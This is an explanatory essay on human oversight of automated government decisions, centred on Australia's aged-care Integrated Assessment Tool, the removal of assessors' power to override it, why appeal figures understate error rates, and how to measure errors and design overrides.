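Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but he thinks giving it more freedom to carry out particular tasks is often desirable and will save lives. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) lists his examples as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Amodei added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to reduce job disruption and limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

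The distinction between a task and government is clear for a cancer drug but less clear for most decisions by public agencies. An agency may work out a disabled woman's hours of home care as if it were a task, but for her it is government, because the decision determines when she can get out of bed and she cannot refuse it and go elsewhere.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. His office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

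Human control could mean that parliament can switch a system off, that an official can reverse any of its decisions, or that an official makes every decision. The Department for Work and Pensions could argue that it already meets the strictest of these standards, because it says its staff make the final decision on every claim its models select.

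## Correcting the system once it is in use

In Australia, a human official signs every decision about how much home care an older person receives, but since November 2025 that official has had no power to change it. One algorithm sets the person's level of funding and another rates how urgently they need help. The assessor who spoke to the person cannot replace either result, even if it looks wrong. An agency that stops its staff from correcting results needs another way to find the system's mistakes, and so far Australia has relied mainly on people asking for a review.

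### From answers to a level of care

The system, called the Integrated Assessment Tool, is used in a programme named Support at Home. An assessor visits or telephones an older person and fills in a long form about their health, abilities and circumstances. The form includes 11 established clinical tests, such as those for mobility, memory and depression, which assessors use where they seem relevant. The algorithm then applies rules to the answers and puts the person in one of eight classes, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* explains.

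Internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describe the algorithm's three steps. It first accounts for what the person can do for themselves, then for how well their needs are already being met, for example by a relative. Last, it adjusts for "compounding factors" that make one person's case more complicated than another's when both have similar abilities and help. This third step uses regression equations, which are formulas that analysts fit to past data. The published rules set out the first two steps but not these equations.

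Assessors can also write notes in their own words to help them draw up a support plan, but the algorithm does not use these notes. If an assessor wrote that a woman had twice left the gas on, the note would not affect her funding unless an answer elsewhere on the form reflected the same danger.

Priority depends on a separate points system, which the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) sets out.

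| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs home support urgently | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment, such as dementia | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Is an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person | 1 |
| Lives in a small rural town or remote area and has waited more than six months | 1 |

Five points make a case urgent, and the person should get care within a month. Four points give high priority. Two or three give medium priority, with an estimated wait of six to seven months. People with fewer than two points wait seven to eight months.

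A woman in Sydney who has dementia, lives alone and needs help urgently scores 4 out of 5. If she is not Indigenous and her housing is secure, she cannot reach 5 however ill she becomes. The government made one exception in June 2026, when it gave everyone with motor neurone disease the full 5 points.

At the end of 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue had urgent priority. That count understates how common urgent cases are, because people with urgent priority should leave the queue first. But they also received only 1 percent of the places the government released in the first quarter of 2026.

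### Why assessors lost the override

Guidance from May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust the algorithm's result, according to HelloCare (2025), a news site on aged care. On 31 October, the day before a new Aged Care Act took effect, the department told assessment organisations that, for continuing care at home, assessors now had to accept the class the algorithm gave. They could still recommend short-term programmes or a residential home.

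The department's legal reason was that the rules under the new Act prescribe the criteria for each class, so an official who chose a different class would be acting without authority. This explains why assessors had to comply, but the government wrote the rules and could have left room for judgement. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that when senators asked in April 2026 who had removed the override, an official answered that the decision was "made by government".

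The government justifies the change by arguing that the old system was unfair. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible, told the senators that people with similar clinical needs had received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20 to 25 percent of home-care packages at the highest level in 2024–25, but in some places they approved as many as 60 percent. People had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh linked to packages larger than they needed. The department also says that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules distribute it consistently and equitably.

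Part of this evidence has other explanations. Some places may have frailer residents, and some people leave money unspent because they cannot find a carer. Still, differences in need are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 20 and 60 percent. When the budget is fixed, a generous assessor in one town leaves less for people elsewhere.

An algorithm can assign classes consistently and still get them wrong. The Inspector-General, an independent official who monitors the aged-care system, argues that the algorithm puts too much weight on physical ability at the start. A man with dementia may be physically able to shower but unable to do it safely without someone watching. If the algorithm rates him as independent, it will do the same to everyone like him, and they will all receive too little support.

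### What the trials and inquiries tested

The department often cites a 2023 trial that collected 22,002 assessments. It used the data to build the classification system, which does not test whether the finished system classifies people correctly. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data and mainly considered whether they were good enough for a system that would at first run alongside existing funding decisions. It called such a period "prudent" before a system determines anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

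Taylor Fry also found that assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The trial therefore produced less information about dementia than its size suggests, which matters because critics say the algorithm underestimates the needs of people with dementia.

Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts scored how much support a given set of answers called for. These scores are a proxy for need, and the article adds that no study has examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

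The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced a result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One was to give people plain explanations, a way to seek review, and access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body that audits automated decisions.

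The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. The report is therefore strong evidence that the system lacks safeguards, but it does not show that many people are in the wrong class.

In reply, the department pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department could use the 2024–25 assessments to see which classes a new formula would give to past applicants, but to show that those classes were right, it would also have needed a separate judgement of what each person required or a record of how they fared.

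### Why appeals mislead

According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*, Pugh also tried to reassure senators in June 2026 by saying that only 0.5 percent of the 212,549 people assessed since November had asked for a review. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* puts the number of requests at 989, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system.

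By early June the department had finalised 606 of these requests. It changed the decision in 132 cases and upheld it in 92. People withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 65 are unexplained. Each side in the dispute could cite a figure that suited its argument.

| The 132 changed decisions as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All assessments | 0.06% |
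| All finalised requests | 22% |
| Requests that ended with a decision upheld or changed | 59% |

None of these is the system's error rate, because people who ask for a review are not typical. Suppose an agency makes 200,000 decisions and receives 1,000 appeals, of which 600 rightly succeed. The next table shows two very different systems that would produce these figures.

| | Few errors | Many errors |
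|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 600 (0.3%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| Share of wrongly treated people who appeal | 100% | 3% |
| Successful appeals | 600 | 600 |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 400 | 400 |

To tell the two apart, the agency has to know how many wrongly treated people never appealed, and the appeals cannot tell it that.

Appeals can also mislead an agency about which group suffers more errors. Suppose 1,000 people have a relative who handles their paperwork. The system gets 50 of their cases wrong, and 25 of those people appeal. Another 1,000 people live alone with dementia. The system gets 200 of their cases wrong, but only 10 of those 200 people appeal. The agency will receive more than twice as many justified appeals from the first group, although the second suffers four times as many errors.

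The rules in Australia make such a pattern likely. A person or their registered supporter must ask for a review in writing within 28 days of receiving the decision. The Inspector-General says formal complaints similarly place the most burden on people who are vulnerable, have suffered trauma or lack support. Hardly anyone complains about receiving too much, so appeals would not reveal an algorithm that wasted money by putting people in classes that were too high.

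### Looking for errors directly

An easy first step is to record when assessors disagree with the algorithm. Before seeing its result, assessors could write down the class they would choose. Officials could not tell the Senate how often the people who approve assessments had challenged a result. Yet the software already prompts anyone who uses the remaining override function for a reason, and the department's papers describe monitoring its use to catch overrides that break the guidance. The department could use the same kind of record to see where experienced staff think the algorithm fails.

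Such records would still be incomplete, since assessors may stop writing down opinions that change nothing. The agency should also draw cases at random, including those nobody appealed, and have experts reassess these people without knowing their class. If the experts judged that 80 people in a sample of 1,000 had a class that was too low, the true figure would probably be between 6 and 10 percent. A sample of this size would require about as many reassessments as there have been requests for review, and would provide an estimate of the error rate that the requests can't.

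Experts also disagree with one another, so two of them should assess each person separately. If they differ in 15 percent of cases and the algorithm differs from each of them in 17 percent, the algorithm is about as reliable as another expert. If it differs from each of them in 40 percent, mostly by assigning a lower class, people are probably losing care they need.

Expert opinion is still a proxy for welfare, so the agency should follow what happens to people afterwards. It could record falls, hospital admissions, moves into residential homes and deaths, and ask people how they are coping. A society of geriatricians told ministers in April 2026 that the tool did not adequately capture frailty, which the society called the leading predictor of hospital admission and death among older Australians. The department could test this by checking whether frail people go to hospital more often than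 others in the same class.

Outcomes can also show whether assessors have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose that, among 10,000 people in one class, assessors would have put 1,000 in a higher one. If 30 percent of those 1,000 go into hospital within a year, compared with 20 percent of the other 9,000, the assessors noticed a danger that the form did not capture. As long as assessors cannot override the result, their opinions do not affect anyone's funding, which makes the comparison easier to interpret.

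A higher risk does not prove that more home care would have helped, just as the household most likely to face eviction may gain little from a grant. To measure the effect of funding, analysts could compare people just above and just below the line between two classes, as Perdomo and colleagues did with Wisconsin's dropout labels. Comparing whole classes would be misleading because people in higher classes are in worse health to begin with.

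Publishing the rules also lets outsiders look for faults. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use the information to reproduce assessment results. Reproducing results is a good practical test of openness, because a university that can enter a person's answers and get the same class can also change one answer at a time and see which people gain or lose.

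Finally, the agency should decide in advance what result would make it suspend the system, because officials who have defended a system in public will be tempted to explain away bad news. Suppose the agency will accept a class that is clearly too low for at most 5 percent of people, and it checks 1,000 people at random. If it suspends the system only when it is 95 percent confident that the rate is above 5 percent, it will act once it finds about 63 such cases. If it keeps the system only when it is 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent, it will act at 39. The second rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the system, which seems right when a mistake can send someone into a residential home against their wishes.

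Suspending the system also requires a substitute, or older people will wait even longer. The median time from application to the start of continuing services was already 347 days, according to a departmental report from April 2026. The simplest substitute is to let assessors choose the class again, within a fixed budget.

### When overrides help

Critics of the tool mostly want assessors to be able to override its results again. Hal Swerissen, a professor of public health, told SBS News (2026) that he welcomed standard processes, but that any algorithm would make some mistakes and assessors should be able to correct them. This is reasonable if assessors can tell which results are mistakes. Evidence from other public services on whether they can is mixed.

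For a time, a software fault gave staff at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff had other information about the family, so they did not depend on the score alone.

Angelova and colleagues found that about 90 percent of bail judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 percent made more accurate decisions than the algorithm.

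Many officials who can override a system's decisions rarely do. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group, reported that job-centre clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred results, partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors. The doctors who could have corrected the medical-cost scores in the US also changed little. If staff have no time to disagree, a low override rate does not show that a system is nearly always right.

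Australian assessors have some advantages over the judges. They may spend up to three hours on a complex case, and they hear things the algorithm never uses. But they conduct about 24 percent of assessments by telephone, so in those cases they can't see how someone moves around a kitchen. They also feel sympathy for the person they are assessing and don't meet the people further back in the queue. If assessors raised one person in ten to a class that cost 50 percent more, total spending would rise by 5 percent. With a fixed budget, the programme could then serve about 5 percent fewer people.

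### Full override or exceptional cases

*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate passed a bill on 2 July 2026 to restore the override, although the governing Labor party opposed it. The bill would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result and give anyone assessed since November 2025 a right to a new assessment if they believe the algorithm got theirs wrong. The Ombudsman later recommended a law to let officials substitute another decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

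The government prefers a narrower approach. It announced a way for assessment organisations to refer cases to the head of the department when the tool has not captured a person's needs. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. The Inspector-General thinks the plan falls well short of an independent clinical decision.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the algorithm gives 1,000 of 10,000 people the wrong class.

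| Remedy | Wrong classes corrected | Right classes made wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Full override, careful assessors | 700 | 450 | 750 |
| Full override, less careful assessors | 700 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Referral of exceptional cases | 180 | 5 | 825 |

Full override reduces the number of errors if

e × c > (1 − e) × s,

where e is the share of classes that are wrong, c the share of those that assessors correct, and s the share of right classes that they spoil. With e at 10 percent and c at 70 percent, assessors can spoil up to 7.8 percent of the right classes before they do more harm than good. If the algorithm is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the limit falls to 1.4 percent. The case for an override is therefore stronger the more often the algorithm is wrong, and nobody has measured how often that is. The count also treats all errors alike. If leaving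 someone with too little care is much worse than giving someone too much, an override can be worth having even when it increases the number of errors.

Referring cases to senior officials does less damage if assessors judge badly, but it suits rare and unusual cases. If the algorithm underestimates the needs of everyone who has dementia but can still walk and dress, it will get many ordinary cases wrong. Senior officials, who are also responsible for the budget, would have to correct these decisions one at a time while each person waited for care. An error this common calls for a change to the formula.

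The government has also made it easier to correct the answers. Since 29 June 2026, an assessment can go back to the assessor to fix a clear error in what they entered. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert's complaint that such editing is inefficient and avoids deeper questions about the tool. Editing could also tempt a conscientious assessor to adjust the answers until the algorithm gives the class they think is right. The person might get suitable care, but the records would then make the algorithm look more accurate than it is, and analysts might use those records to refine it. An open override, with a written reason, would change the class without falsifying the answers.

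As a middle course, the agency could first let assessors override the system where they are most likely to know better, such as in dementia cases they have assessed in person. It could limit the total extra cost, check a random sample of overrides, and compare outcomes for people whose class was changed with outcomes for similar people whose class stayed the same. It could then extend the power to override where overrides helped and withdraw it where they did not. New York's bail data support this approach, since the algorithm did best when it decided only the kinds of cases that judges got wrong.

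The government has set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms. It has also announced an independent review of how they set classes and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers reassess a random sample of people, including those who never complained, the government can use the resulting error rate to choose between the two remedies.
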